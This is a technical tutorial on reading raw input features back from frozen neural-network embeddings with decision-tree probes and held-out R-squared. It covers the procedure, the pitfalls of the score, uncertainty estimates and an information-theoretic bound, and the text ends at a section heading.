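# Reading raw input features back from learned embeddings with decision trees and R-squared

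## What is the test, and how is it run?

A neural network transforms its input numbers layer by layer until the last layer produces an output such as a forecast or a class label. Researchers often want to know how much of the original input can be recovered from a layer partway through. To find out, they can collect the numbers the network computes at that layer and train a much simpler model, such as a decision tree, to predict the original measurements from them. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no thresholds. The researchers then score the tree's predictions on cases not used to fit it, using R-squared, which compares the tree's squared error with the error of always guessing the average.

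Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's rainfall from a weather station's readings of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed. These measured quantities are its *raw input features*. (In an image network, a raw feature would be the brightness of one pixel.) The first few layers, called the *encoder*, combine the readings into, say, 64 numbers, and later layers turn those numbers into a forecast. The list of 64 numbers is the *embedding* of that day's readings, and each number is a *coordinate*. The coordinates have no labels. Coordinate 17 may rise with humidity, with humidity on cold days only, or with something meteorologists have no word for. Temperature may have no coordinate of its own and exist only as a pattern across a dozen of them.

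A *probe*, or readout, is a separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's embeddings. The network stays *frozen* while the probe trains, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in its own training, no longer change. If they could change, the network could adapt to the probe and start storing temperature in a form that is easier to read than before. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing the system.

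A flexible enough probe can memorise its training cases, so the experimenter has to score it on *held-out data*, meaning cases used neither to fit the probe nor to choose its settings. An input's *recoverability* is how well a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data. The definition has to specify the kind of probe because a tree, a weighted sum and a second neural network can give different results for the same embedding.

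### A probe whose target is the input

Most probes instead look for a property that the model was not given as input. Belinkov (2021) describes the usual setup in *Probing Classifiers*. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and its layer *l* produces an internal representation *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. A separate classifier *g* then maps that representation to a property *z*, typically a linguistic one. In Belinkov's example, *f* classifies the sentiment of a text, and *g* is trained to predict parts of speech from *f*'s internal representation. The part-of-speech labels are not part of *f*'s input and come from a separate, annotated dataset.

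A raw-feature test uses part of the input *x* as the probe's target in place of *z*. The data already contain these targets, so no labeling is needed, and a perfect score is known to be possible because the feature can be copied exactly from the input. A label may not be perfectly predictable even from the complete input, so some studies, Belinkov reports, train a dedicated model on the raw input to estimate the best attainable score. Anything the probe fails to recover in a raw-feature test was therefore lost between the input and the probe's prediction. The encoder may have dropped it, the experimenter may have averaged it away when condensing a large layer, or the probe may have been too weak or trained on too few examples to find it.

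Depth also affects the two kinds of target differently. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier at successive points of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict what each picture showed. Its error rate on validation images was 99% using the pixels and 31% using the last block of layers. Yet no layer can contain information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio express this with the data processing inequality: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries at most as much information about *X* as *Y* does. The deep layers of ResNet-50 make the class easier for a linear classifier to predict, but they hold no more information about the pixels than earlier layers do, and normally less. A probe of limited power can still predict a raw feature better from a deeper layer than from a shallower one if the deeper layer happens to represent that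 feature more simply.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a test similar to the raw-feature test on image networks. They took the small patch of numbers that a layer's filters read, passed it through that one layer, and used a probe to reconstruct the patch from the result. Like the tree test, theirs needs no labels and reports R-squared on held-out patches. Their probes were linear, with small neural networks added in some runs. The patch is a piece of the picture only at the first layer. At deeper layers it is the output of the preceding layer, so a score there describes one step of the processing and gives little information about the whole path from the pixels.

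### Why researchers run it

One reason to run the test is to help interpret a model. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) study tabular transformers, which apply an architecture from language processing to tables of mixed measurements. They write that these networks almost completely lose the marginal effects of features, meaning each column's separate influence on the prediction. Whether a column can still be read from inside the network is a more basic question that should be settled first. For example, an explanation that says the later layers use the temperature can be right only if those layers receive some information about it.

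The same test can also be applied to text models. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) used regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to compute 128 features of each query, then trained probes to predict all 128 from the frozen embeddings of seven Qwen2.5 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These features are not quite raw inputs, because they are calculated from the text and the network never receives them as numbers. The procedure is otherwise the same as the tree test, but with ridge regression (a linear probe with a penalty on large weights) and a small neural network in place of the tree.

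Earth-observation models condense satellite data into embeddings, and researchers who analyse these in place of the imagery need to know what information they preserve. *NeurEO* (2026) addresses this with methods from computational neuroscience. It describes tuning surfaces for every pairing of an embedding coordinate with a hypothesis about what that coordinate might encode, much as a physiologist charts which stimuli make a neuron fire, and then extends the analysis to groups of coordinates. A readout test instead starts from a quantity the scientist cares about, such as surface temperature, and measures how well the whole embedding predicts it.

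A third reason is privacy, where a high score is bad news. If an outsider can work back from embeddings to inputs, stored embeddings need the same protection as the records behind them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) presented SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors a language model has computed at every position. It tries candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first position until one reproduces the first vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the second position. Nikolaou and colleagues note that an adversary might get such vectors from a leaked cache, a shared inference pipeline or a programming interface that exposes intermediate representations.

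SIPIT is not a probe, because it trains nothing and needs the model itself to test its guesses. It works because different prompts almost never produce the same vectors. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), this means that recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A shallow tree has no access to the model and can make only a few cuts along single coordinates, so it measures only how easily the input can be read, not whether it is present.

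For other purposes, losing an input is not a fault. Alain and Bengio give the example of a classifier that reports whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. The answer amounts to at most one bit of information, far less than the photograph contains, and keeping every blade of grass through to the last layer would not help the network with the task. They add that the photograph's computer file, printed as raw code, contains more information than the picture a person sees, but only the picture would let anyone spot the lion in time. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, state the common hypothesis that representations collapse irrelevant differences between images, such as illumination or viewpoint, and *should* therefore have no unique inverse.

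So the same low score can be welcome in a lion detector but alarming in an embedding that a laboratory distributes for general use. In the rainfall network, it would depend on the feature. A forecaster would be suspicious if the embedding lost the pressure, but losing the station's serial number is harmless.

### Where the parts come from

The test uses decision trees to predict raw features from embeddings and scores the predictions by held-out R-squared. This exact combination has no recognised founding paper, and its parts were developed separately.

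Probing developed in research on language. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Some early probing tasks already tested for facts about the input. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) describes three tasks for a classifier given a sentence's embedding: predicting how many words the sentence had, whether a given word occurred in it, and what order its words were in. For the second task, the negative examples were words that served as positive examples for other sentences. This forced the classifier to relate the word to the sentence, whereas with random words from the whole corpus it could have scored well just by learning which words are frequent. In the same year, Alain and Bengio applied linear classifiers to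 image networks to predict the class label. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers.

Reconstruction began with pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the embedding $\Phi_0$ of an image and searched for a picture $x$ that would yield nearly the same one, by minimising

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The first term measures how far the candidate's embedding lies from the given one. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises pictures that do not look natural. The search starts from random noise and improves the candidate in small steps. Several runs on the 1,000 numbers near the end of a recognition network produced several different pictures, all practically equivalent to the network. The differences between the pictures show what the network discards, which a single score cannot do. But the penalty also adds general knowledge about images,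 and Spiridonov and colleagues object that such a reconstruction mixes what the layers retained with what the method assumed about natural images.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct the image from a recognition network's features. Mahendran and Vedaldi had noted earlier attempts to learn an inverse and thought the approach complicated, because the inverse is usually not unique. Dosovitskiy and Brox still recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the recognition network's final class probabilities. Their inverting network is effectively a very large probe, since it is a learned readout with the raw input as its target.

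Brunner, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on text in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They paired the input vectors of tokens in the language model BERT with the same tokens' vectors at a later layer, then trained a regression to predict the input vector from the later one. They counted a token as identifiable if its own input vector was closer to the prediction than any other input vector in the sentence.

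A third line of work concerns *disentangled* representations, in which separate coordinates stand for separate causes of variation in the data. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) reviews the ways of scoring them. One approach is to train regressors or classifiers to predict each underlying factor from the embedding. The review uses the term *explicitness* to mean that the factors can be fully retrieved. A raw-feature test has similar mechanics, but for an image its targets would be the pixels rather than the factors that generated them, such as the position and size of a shape.

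Decision trees have also been used on embeddings before. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (2022) describes a tree that uses an image network's embedding coordinates to predict how the network's output will turn out on a given case. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a region of the embedding space defined by a few coordinates. The tree test uses the same method to predict a raw input feature instead of the network's outcome.

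### The procedure

With the rainfall network as the example, a run goes as follows.

1. Freeze the network. Fix its weights, and switch off anything random that operates only during training, such as dropout, which silences a random share of the units. Otherwise the same day's readings will give a different embedding on each pass. Anyone who fits probes while the network is still training has to block the probe's error signal from flowing back into the encoder. Saving the embeddings to a file first achieves the same thing with less trouble.

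2. Choose a layer, and decide how to condense it. A tree needs one list of fixed length per case, and many layers produce a whole sequence or grid of vectors: one for each token of a text, or one for each patch of an image. *Routing Without Embeddings* uses the vector at the last token. Averaging over all tokens is another option. Brunner and colleagues treated every token's vector as a case of its own, which suited them because the token was their target. Sheer size can force the choice. The early layers of Inception v3, an image network, hold a few million numbers per picture, and Alain and Bengio suggest either keeping the same random subset of them every time or averaging each channel over its height and width. They also warn that with too many coordinates a probe can simply overfit, and its readings then mean nothing. Averaging has its own cost, since it erases *where* in the picture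 something was. A probe for one corner pixel would then do badly whatever the encoder had preserved.

3. Store pairs. Run each case through the encoder once and save the embedding beside the raw feature values that went in. Decide whether the target is the reading in its original units or the version after preprocessing. Shifting a feature or multiplying it by a constant does not affect the final score. Clipping extreme values does, and a network that only ever received the clipped reading had no chance to keep the rest. The cases should be as varied as those the conclusion is meant to cover. In the Earth-observation embeddings that *NeurEO* examines, the number of independent directions of variation grew as the sample took in more patches of ground, so a small or uniform sample makes coordinates look more redundant than they are.

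4. Split the cases into training, validation and test sets, by group. The group is whatever produces near-copies: a patient, a place, a simulated trajectory, or here a weather station. Two readings taken an hour apart at one station have almost the same temperature and almost the same embedding. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the tree can score well by recognising the station and repeating its usual temperature. Brunner and colleagues allotted 70% of their data to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, and kept all tokens of a sentence in the same set. Spiridonov and colleagues drew one patch from each image, 40,000 for training and 8,000 for evaluation, so that no two patches from the same picture could land on opposite sides.

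5. Fit one tree per feature: one for temperature, another for pressure, and so on. A single tree could predict all the features together, but then each threshold would be a compromise among them, and the score for pressure would depend on which other features happened to be on the list.

6. Choose each tree's depth on the validation data. Depth is the number of thresholds a case may pass through on its way to a leaf. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, one of depth 10 has up to 1,024, and with enough leaves a tree can give each training case a leaf of its own. Fit trees of several depths on the training set, compare their errors on the validation set, and keep the best. *Routing Without Embeddings* selects the settings of its probes in the same way, trying seven strengths of penalty for the linear probe and four configurations of the neural network.

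7. Score the chosen tree once on the test set, and report an R-squared for each feature. Once is the important word. Someone who looks at the test score, adjusts the depth and looks again has turned the test set into a second validation set, and the final figure will flatter the embedding. The same steps, repeated on comparison embeddings such as those of an untrained network, give the score something to stand beside.

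Categorical features need a different kind of tree and a different score. R-squared is a measure for numbers, and a category such as soil type has no numerical order, even when the data file codes it as 1, 2 and 3. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that predictor-based scores can handle categories if a suitable predictor is chosen, which here means a classification tree. This tree selects thresholds that make each side as uniform as possible, commonly measured by Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from the same side belong to different categories. Each leaf predicts its most frequent category. The tree's score is accuracy or a similar measure, which should not be averaged with the R-squared values of the numerical features.

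Angles cause a less obvious problem. Wind directions of 359 and 1 degree are nearly the same, but a tree that predicts the plain number will treat them as opposite extremes, and a leaf containing both will average them to 180 degrees, the opposite direction. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the same break in the scale when a representation stores an angle as a single value, and note that using its sine and cosine together avoids it. The experimenter can also convert the target this way, fitting one tree to the sine and another to the cosine.

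Missing readings affect only the tree's target, because the encoder produces a complete embedding even when an input is missing. If the humidity sensor failed on some days, those days are left out of the humidity tree's data but kept for the other trees. Filling the gaps with the average humidity would be a mistake, because R-squared would then partly measure how well the tree predicts the filler. The network still received some value on those days, perhaps a zero or a special marker, so whether the reading was missing is itself a raw feature that a separate yes-or-no tree can test for.

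### How a tree chooses a split

Step 5 hides the only real computation. To make its first cut, the fitting algorithm goes through every coordinate and every threshold that would separate the training cases differently. For coordinate $k$ and threshold $t$ it puts the cases with $z_k \le t$ on the left and the others on the right, takes the mean of the raw feature on each side, and adds up the squared errors:

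$$\sum_{\text{left}} (x - \bar{x}_{\text{left}})^2 + \sum_{\text{right}} (x - \bar{x}_{\text{right}})^2.$$

The pair $(k, t)$ with the smallest total becomes the first split. The algorithm then repeats the search within each side until it reaches the maximum depth. With 10,000 training cases and 768 coordinates, the first search covers up to 7.7 million candidates. An ordinary computer handles this easily because it can sort the cases once per coordinate and update the sums as the threshold moves.

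The test can be worked through by hand with four training cases and one coordinate. The coordinate takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the raw feature takes 2, 4, 6 and 8. Only three splits are possible, and by convention each threshold lies halfway between two neighbouring values.

| Threshold | Left side | Right side | Means | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 2 and 6 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
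| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 3 and 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 0.85 | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 4 and 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The middle split has the smallest error, so the tree uses it, predicting 3 when the coordinate is at most 0.5 and 7 when it is larger.

A second coordinate has the values 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 for the same four cases. Its best split puts the features 2 and 6 on one side and 4 and 8 on the other, with a squared error of 16, barely better than the error of 20 from predicting the overall mean of 5 for every case. The algorithm therefore splits on the first coordinate and leaves the second unused. A fitted tree thus also shows which coordinates helped with prediction. However, the algorithm chooses splits greedily, taking the best cut at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow better cuts later.

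The choice of threshold can be sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second case's feature were 5 instead of 4, the best threshold on the first coordinate would move from 0.5 to 0.15, and the predictions would be 2 and about 6.3. Shen, Dong and Priebe (2025), in *Decision Tree Embedding by Leaf-Means*, identify this high estimation variance as the weakness of single trees. Having thousands of cases reduces the variance but doesn't eliminate it. A deep tree can also overfit. If the tree can keep splitting, it will give each of the four cases its own leaf and reproduce the training values perfectly, and it would do so even if the four feature values had been shuffled among the cases.

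That is why the experimenter tests the tree on cases that were not used to build it. For example, four held-out cases might have coordinate values of 0.15, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. The original tree, with its one threshold at 0.5, puts the first two on the left and the last two on the right, so it predicts 3, 3, 7 and 7. The true values are 3, 5, 7 and 9.

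## What does a held-out R-squared score show?

Two of the tree's four held-out predictions are exact and two are too low by 2, so the squared errors add up to 8. Whether 8 is large depends on how much the feature varies in the first place. R-squared, written $R^2$, therefore compares it with the squared error of a baseline that predicts the mean for every case:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}}{\text{SST}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

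Here $x_i$ is the feature's true value in case $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. SSE is the sum of squared errors and SST is the total sum of squares. The four true values, 3, 5, 7 and 9, have a mean of 6, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so SST is 20 and $R^2 = 1 - 8/20 = 0.6$. The same tree had a squared error of 4 against a total of 20 on its training cases, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.8, but the score to report is the held-out 0.6.

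People often read the score as a share of variance, so that 0.6 means the predictions account for 60% of it. This makes predictions with high scores sound more accurate than they are, because variance is in squared units. The typical error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) is the feature's standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. If temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees, a score of 0.9 still leaves a typical error of 2.5 degrees, and 0.99 leaves 0.8.

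### Which mean is the baseline?

In the formula, $\bar{x}$ could be the mean of the test cases or of the training cases. The training cases in the example had a mean of 5. The squared distances of the held-out values from 5 are 4, 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 24, so using the training mean raises the score to $1 - 8/24 = 0.67$. The test mean gives the lowest score of any constant, because the squared distances of any $n$ numbers from a constant $c$ add up to the squared distances from their own mean $\bar{x}$ plus $n(c - \bar{x})^2$.

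*Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015), a guide for chemists who predict molecular properties, recommends the test mean because it is simpler and more conservative. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) favors the training mean. It defines the score as a comparison of two prediction models, and the simpler model, like the probe, can use only the training data. The Python function *r2_score* in scikit-learn receives only the true and predicted values, so it has to use the test mean.

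The choice of baseline hardly matters with a large random split, but it can matter a lot when the data are split by weather station. If the test stations are on average one standard deviation colder than the training stations, using the training mean instead of the test mean as the baseline doubles SST and raises a score of 0.6 to 0.8. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore name the baseline.

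Researchers with few cases often use cross-validation, which divides the data into folds and holds out each fold in turn, so each fold has its own training mean. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single case. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (2016) points out that always predicting the training mean then scores below 0 if the baseline is the mean of the whole dataset. Leaving out a high value lowers the mean of the rest, and leaving out a low value raises it, so each error is $n/(n-1)$ times the case's distance from the overall mean. The score is therefore $1 - (n/(n-1))^2$, which is −0.78 for 4 cases and −0.02 for 100.

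Hawinkel and colleagues used simulations to compare ways of combining the folds. Adding up the squared errors over all folds and then computing a single $R^2$ gave an unbiased estimate. Averaging the $R^2$ values from each fold, each computed against that fold's own mean, gave scores that were far too low in small samples and still somewhat low with 100 cases.

### Scores of 1, 0 and below 0

A score of 1 means that every prediction was exact, and 0 means that the probe did only as well as always predicting the mean of the true values. A negative score means that it did worse. Despite its name, $R^2$ is not always the square of a number, and it has no lower limit. The scikit-learn documentation gives an example with true values 1, 2 and 3 and predictions 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

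Hawinkel and colleagues list three possible causes of a negative score: the predictors contain too little information, there are too few cases to fit the model, or the model is unsuited to the task. In the tree test, the cause is usually overfitting. Suppose the embedding has no information about pressure, and the tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds one training case. Each prediction is then the pressure on some unrelated day. The difference between two unrelated readings has twice the variance of a single reading, so the score is about −1. A tree that fits only noise scores about as far below 0 on new cases as it scored above 0 on its training cases. Choosing the depth on validation data limits overfitting, so a feature the embedding has lost should score close to 0. Some scores will still be slightly negative, and replacing them with 0 before averaging would raise the average.

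The number of training cases affects the score even when the embedding stays the same. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, distinguishes the share of variance that the predictors explain in the whole population from the share that a study of a given size can recover. Held-out $R^2$ measures the second. Tipton's formulas cover linear regression under leave-one-out cross-validation. In the most favourable arrangement of the data, an ordinary linear probe with $p$ coordinates and $n$ cases needs a population share of roughly $(p+1)/n$ to predict as well as the mean. For an embedding of 64 numbers and 650 cases, that is 10%. Skewed coordinates raise the requirement because a few extreme cases have a large influence on the fit. When the paper's simulations had almost as many predictors as cases, scores fell as low as −29. Scores from two layers or two networks are therefore comparable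 only if their probes had the same number of training cases.

If a feature never varies in the test set, its SST is zero and R-squared is undefined. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 if they are not. Border pixels that are black in every image would therefore each score 1.0, even though there was nothing to recover. An experimenter should remove such features before averaging the scores.

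### Squared correlation is a different score

Many studies call the squared correlation between predictions and true values $R^2$. *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models* includes it among the three most common definitions of $R^2$ on test data. For a least-squares regression scored on its own training data, it equals the $R^2$ computed from squared errors. On new data the two usually differ, because adding a constant to all the predictions or rescaling them changes the errors but not the squared correlation.

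In the four-case example, the squared correlation is 0.8, while $R^2$ is 0.6. The predictions follow the true values well but are too low by 1 on average. If every prediction were exactly 10 too high, the correlation would be perfect, but $R^2$ would be $1 - 400/20 = -19$. The example with a score of −3 also has a squared correlation of 1, although its predictions are in reverse order.

An identity separates the differences. With $r$ for the correlation, $s$ for a standard deviation and the test mean as baseline,

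$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_{\hat{x}}}{s_x}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat{x}} - \bar{x}}{s_x}\right)^2.$$

The first subtracted term penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little, and the second penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. In the example, these terms are 0 and 0.2, so a squared correlation of 0.8 gives an $R^2$ of 0.6. Both terms are squares, so they can't be negative, and $R^2$ can never exceed the squared correlation.

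The gap can be wide for an overfitted probe. Tipton calculates that when a least-squares model is expected to score 0, its squared correlation is still about half the share of variance that the predictors explain in the population. Alexander and colleagues also object to drawing a best-fit line through the test predictions and reporting the $R^2$ of that line. Fitting the line uses the test answers to correct the predictions, so the result is no longer a held-out score.

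$R^2$ is a better main score than the correlation, because a probe whose predictions need correcting has not recovered the temperature. The correlation has some merit when the only question is whether the embedding contains the information, since an offset is easy to correct. When the two scores differ noticeably, both are worth reporting, because a large gap often means that the training and test stations differ systematically.

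A third quantity is sometimes also called R-squared. Alexander and colleagues warn that for a regression without an intercept, R and some versions of Excel use zero instead of the mean as the baseline. If temperatures in kelvin have a mean of 288 and a standard deviation of 10, predicting 288 every day scores 0.999 against the zero baseline.

### How an average can hide losses

A network with dozens of inputs produces dozens of scores, and it is tempting to publish one number. Suppose there are three features.

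| Feature | Variance | $R^2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The plain average of the scores is 0.40. Weighting them by variance gives $1 - 2.8/102 = 0.97$, which looks excellent even though the probe recovered almost nothing of two of the three features. The weighted average also depends on the units. Recording feature A in units ten times as large would reduce its variance to 1 and the weighted average to 0.40, without changing the embedding.

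scikit-learn offers both averages and the full list of scores, and it has used the plain average by default since version 0.19. Code that adds up squared errors over all features before dividing produces the variance-weighted version, whether or not its author wanted it.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) met the same problem in a different test. They measured how well an image embedding breaks down into a sum of vectors, one for each concept, such as shape or colour. Their target was the embedding rather than the raw input, but the arithmetic is the same. In an artificial example with two concepts, the first concept dominated the variance, so $R^2$ was 0.991 even though the embedding did not express the second concept at all. When they whitened the embedding, rescaling it so that all directions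 had equal variance, the score fell to 0.564.

Dividing each raw feature by its standard deviation has a similar effect and makes the two averages equal. Full whitening would also remove the correlations between features, but the targets would then be mixtures of temperature, pressure and humidity instead of measured quantities. When each feature has its own tree, the simplest solution is to publish every score and put the lowest ones next to any average.

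### How the test data affect the score

A probe with the same typical error can score well on one test set and badly on another. Suppose it predicts temperature with a typical error of 1 degree. On readings from the whole year, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, $R^2$ is 0.98. On July readings, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it is 0.75, and on readings from a tropical island, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, it is 0. Alexander and colleagues show this with a plot where a wider range of data raises $R^2$ from 0.49 to 0.79 while the errors stay the same. They advise reporting the RMSE as well, since users usually care more about the size of the error.

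Pooling stations can widen the range of temperatures so that a high $R^2$ mostly reflects differences between stations. If 90% of the variance in temperature lies between stations, an embedding that preserves only each station's average temperature can score 0.9 even though it has lost every day-to-day change. Computing $R^2$ within each station, around that station's own mean, reveals the loss.

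*A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* notes that a low $R^2$ can reflect a large amount of noise relative to signal. In most studies, noise in the target limits the score any model can reach. In a raw-feature test, the network received the noisy reading itself, so a perfect score remains possible. But a good encoder may discard the noise and score lower as a result. If the true temperature has a variance of 9 and the thermometer adds independent noise with a variance of 1, an embedding that holds the true temperature exactly and nothing about the noise can score at most 0.9.

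Because the formula squares the errors, one extreme case can dominate the score. Take 100 test cases with an SST of 100 and an SSE of 9, for a score of 0.91. Now add a faulty reading 20 standard deviations above the mean. If the tree predicts the mean for it, the score drops to 0.18. If the tree predicts it correctly, the score rises to 0.98, even though the other 100 predictions are no better. *Be aware of error measures* also criticizes $R^2$ for depending strongly on the range and distribution of the test values. It proposes judging predictions by the mean and standard deviation of their absolute errors, after setting aside the 5% of cases with the largest errors. For the tree test, this measure is best reported alongside $R^2$, because extreme readings may be the ones a user wants the embedding to keep.

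Changing a feature's units does not change its R-squared score, but taking logarithms does. For example, suppose two probes predict rainfall totals of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. One swaps the two smallest, predicting 10, 1, 100 and 1,000. The other gets the first three right but predicts 500 for the largest. The first probe scores higher on the raw totals, and the second scores higher on their logarithms.

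| Predictions | $R^2$ on the original scale | $R^2$ on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 100, 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.60 |
| 1, 10, 100, 500 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

R-squared mainly reflects accuracy on the heaviest rain when computed on the original scale, and proportional accuracy across all amounts when computed on the logarithmic scale. Neither scale is correct in general, but the one the network received is a sensible default. The experimenter should fit and score the tree on the same scale, because a tree fitted to logarithms predicts an average logarithm, and converting that back gives a value below the ordinary average rainfall.

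Categorical features need accuracy or a similar score instead of R-squared. If clay is coded as 1, sand as 2 and peat as 3, a leaf that is half clay and half peat would average to 2, the code for sand. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because if 95% of the test cases are clay, always answering "clay" is 95% accurate. One measure comparable to R-squared is the share of the baseline's mistakes that the tree avoids. A tree with 97% accuracy avoids two of every five of those mistakes, for a score of 0.4.

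### How uncertain is the score?

A score from a small sample can be far from the value a larger study would give. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. Their predictions scored 0.72 for the width of the eighth leaf (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.86), 0.42 for the number of seeds (0.03 to 0.82), and 0.19 for the number of leaves (−0.30 to 0.67). The difference between 0.72 and 0.42 was not statistically significant.

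Their method treats the plants as independent, and Tipton's formulas also assume that the cases are not clustered. Weather readings are clustered, because days at the same station resemble each other. Fifty test stations with 200 days each provide 10,000 cases, but if the squared errors on any two days at one station have a correlation of just 0.1, the uncertainty in the mean squared error is about $\sqrt{1 + 199 \times 0.1} = 4.6$ times what a calculation for independent cases would give.

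The remedy is to resample whole stations, a version of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 stations at random from the 50 test stations, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take all the readings from each drawn station, as many times as it came up, and compute SSE, SST and $R^2$.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

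SSE and SST must come from the same draw because they share the same true values and tend to rise and fall together, especially when the probe predicts poorly. Two embeddings should be compared by scoring both on each draw and taking the interval of the difference, which cancels much of the random variation from which stations were drawn.

This interval applies to one fitted tree, and a different training set would have produced a different tree. To include that variation, the experimenter has to resample the training stations too and refit the tree each time. All copies of a station must stay on the same side of any split, or the tree will be validated on cases it was trained on. The intervals can still be too narrow. In some settings simulated by Hawinkel and colleagues, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. With only five or ten test stations,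 resampling cannot make up for the lack of data from other stations.

### From R-squared to bits

For a feature with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $R^2$ also gives a minimum for how much information the embedding contains about it. Write $X$ for the feature, $\sigma^2$ for its variance, $Z$ for the embedding and $g(Z)$ for the probe's prediction. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from knowing $Z$:

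$$I(X;Z) = h(X) - h(X \mid Z),$$

where $h$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a Gaussian feature, $h(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2)$.

The second term has an upper limit. Anyone who knows $Z$ also knows $g(Z)$, and subtracting a known number from $X$ leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so $h(X \mid Z) = h(X - g(Z) \mid Z)$. Ignoring $Z$ after the subtraction cannot reduce the uncertainty, which means that this is at most $h(X - g(Z))$, the entropy of the probe's error. And among all errors with the same mean square, MSE, a Gaussian error has the greatest entropy, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \, \text{MSE})$. Putting the pieces together,

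$$I(X;Z) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{MSE}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2).$$

An $R^2$ of 0.75 guarantees at least 1 bit of information, 0.9 at least 1.66 bits and 0.99 at least 3.32 bits. Each further bit corresponds to halving the typical error. Raising the score from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds as many bits to this minimum as raising it from 0 to 0.9, although the change looks negligible on the $R^2$ scale.

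The inequality applies to the score the probe would get on unlimited new cases. With a real test set, the lower end of the score's confidence interval is safer to use. The inequality also gives only a minimum. Suppose an embedding preserves the size of a Gaussian feature centred on zero but loses its sign. The best prediction is then always 0, so $R^2$ is 0 even though only one bit is missing.

The formula needs a correction for other distributions. A feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 contains only one bit, so the embedding cannot contain the 3.32 bits about it that the formula gives for a score of 0.99. For a continuous feature, the minimum falls by the difference between the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance and the feature's own entropy. This reduction is about 0.25 bits for a uniformly distributed feature.

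The bound uses each feature's $R^2$ but not its variance, so information and a variance-weighted average of $R^2$ can disagree. Spiridonov and colleagues tested this using Gaussian models of the input patches to four layers of ResNet18, for which they could calculate the information exactly. They compared the trained filters with random ones at four noise levels. In 6 of 16 comparisons, the filters with more information had the lower $R^2$. In three of the four layers, the trained filters had less information than the random ones at every noise level, but in two of those three they had the higher $R^2$ when noise was low. These trained filters recovered the directions in which the patches vary most, while the random filters preserved more of the faint detail. The 16 comparisons come from only four layers, so 6 in 16 is not a reliable estimate of how often the two measures disagree.

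## Why use a decision tree, and when does it mislead?

A decision tree works well when a feature can be recovered from one or two coordinates, even if the relation is curved or has jumps. It does poorly when the encoder has spread the feature over many coordinates, though a linear probe can sometimes recover such a feature exactly.

### What trees do well

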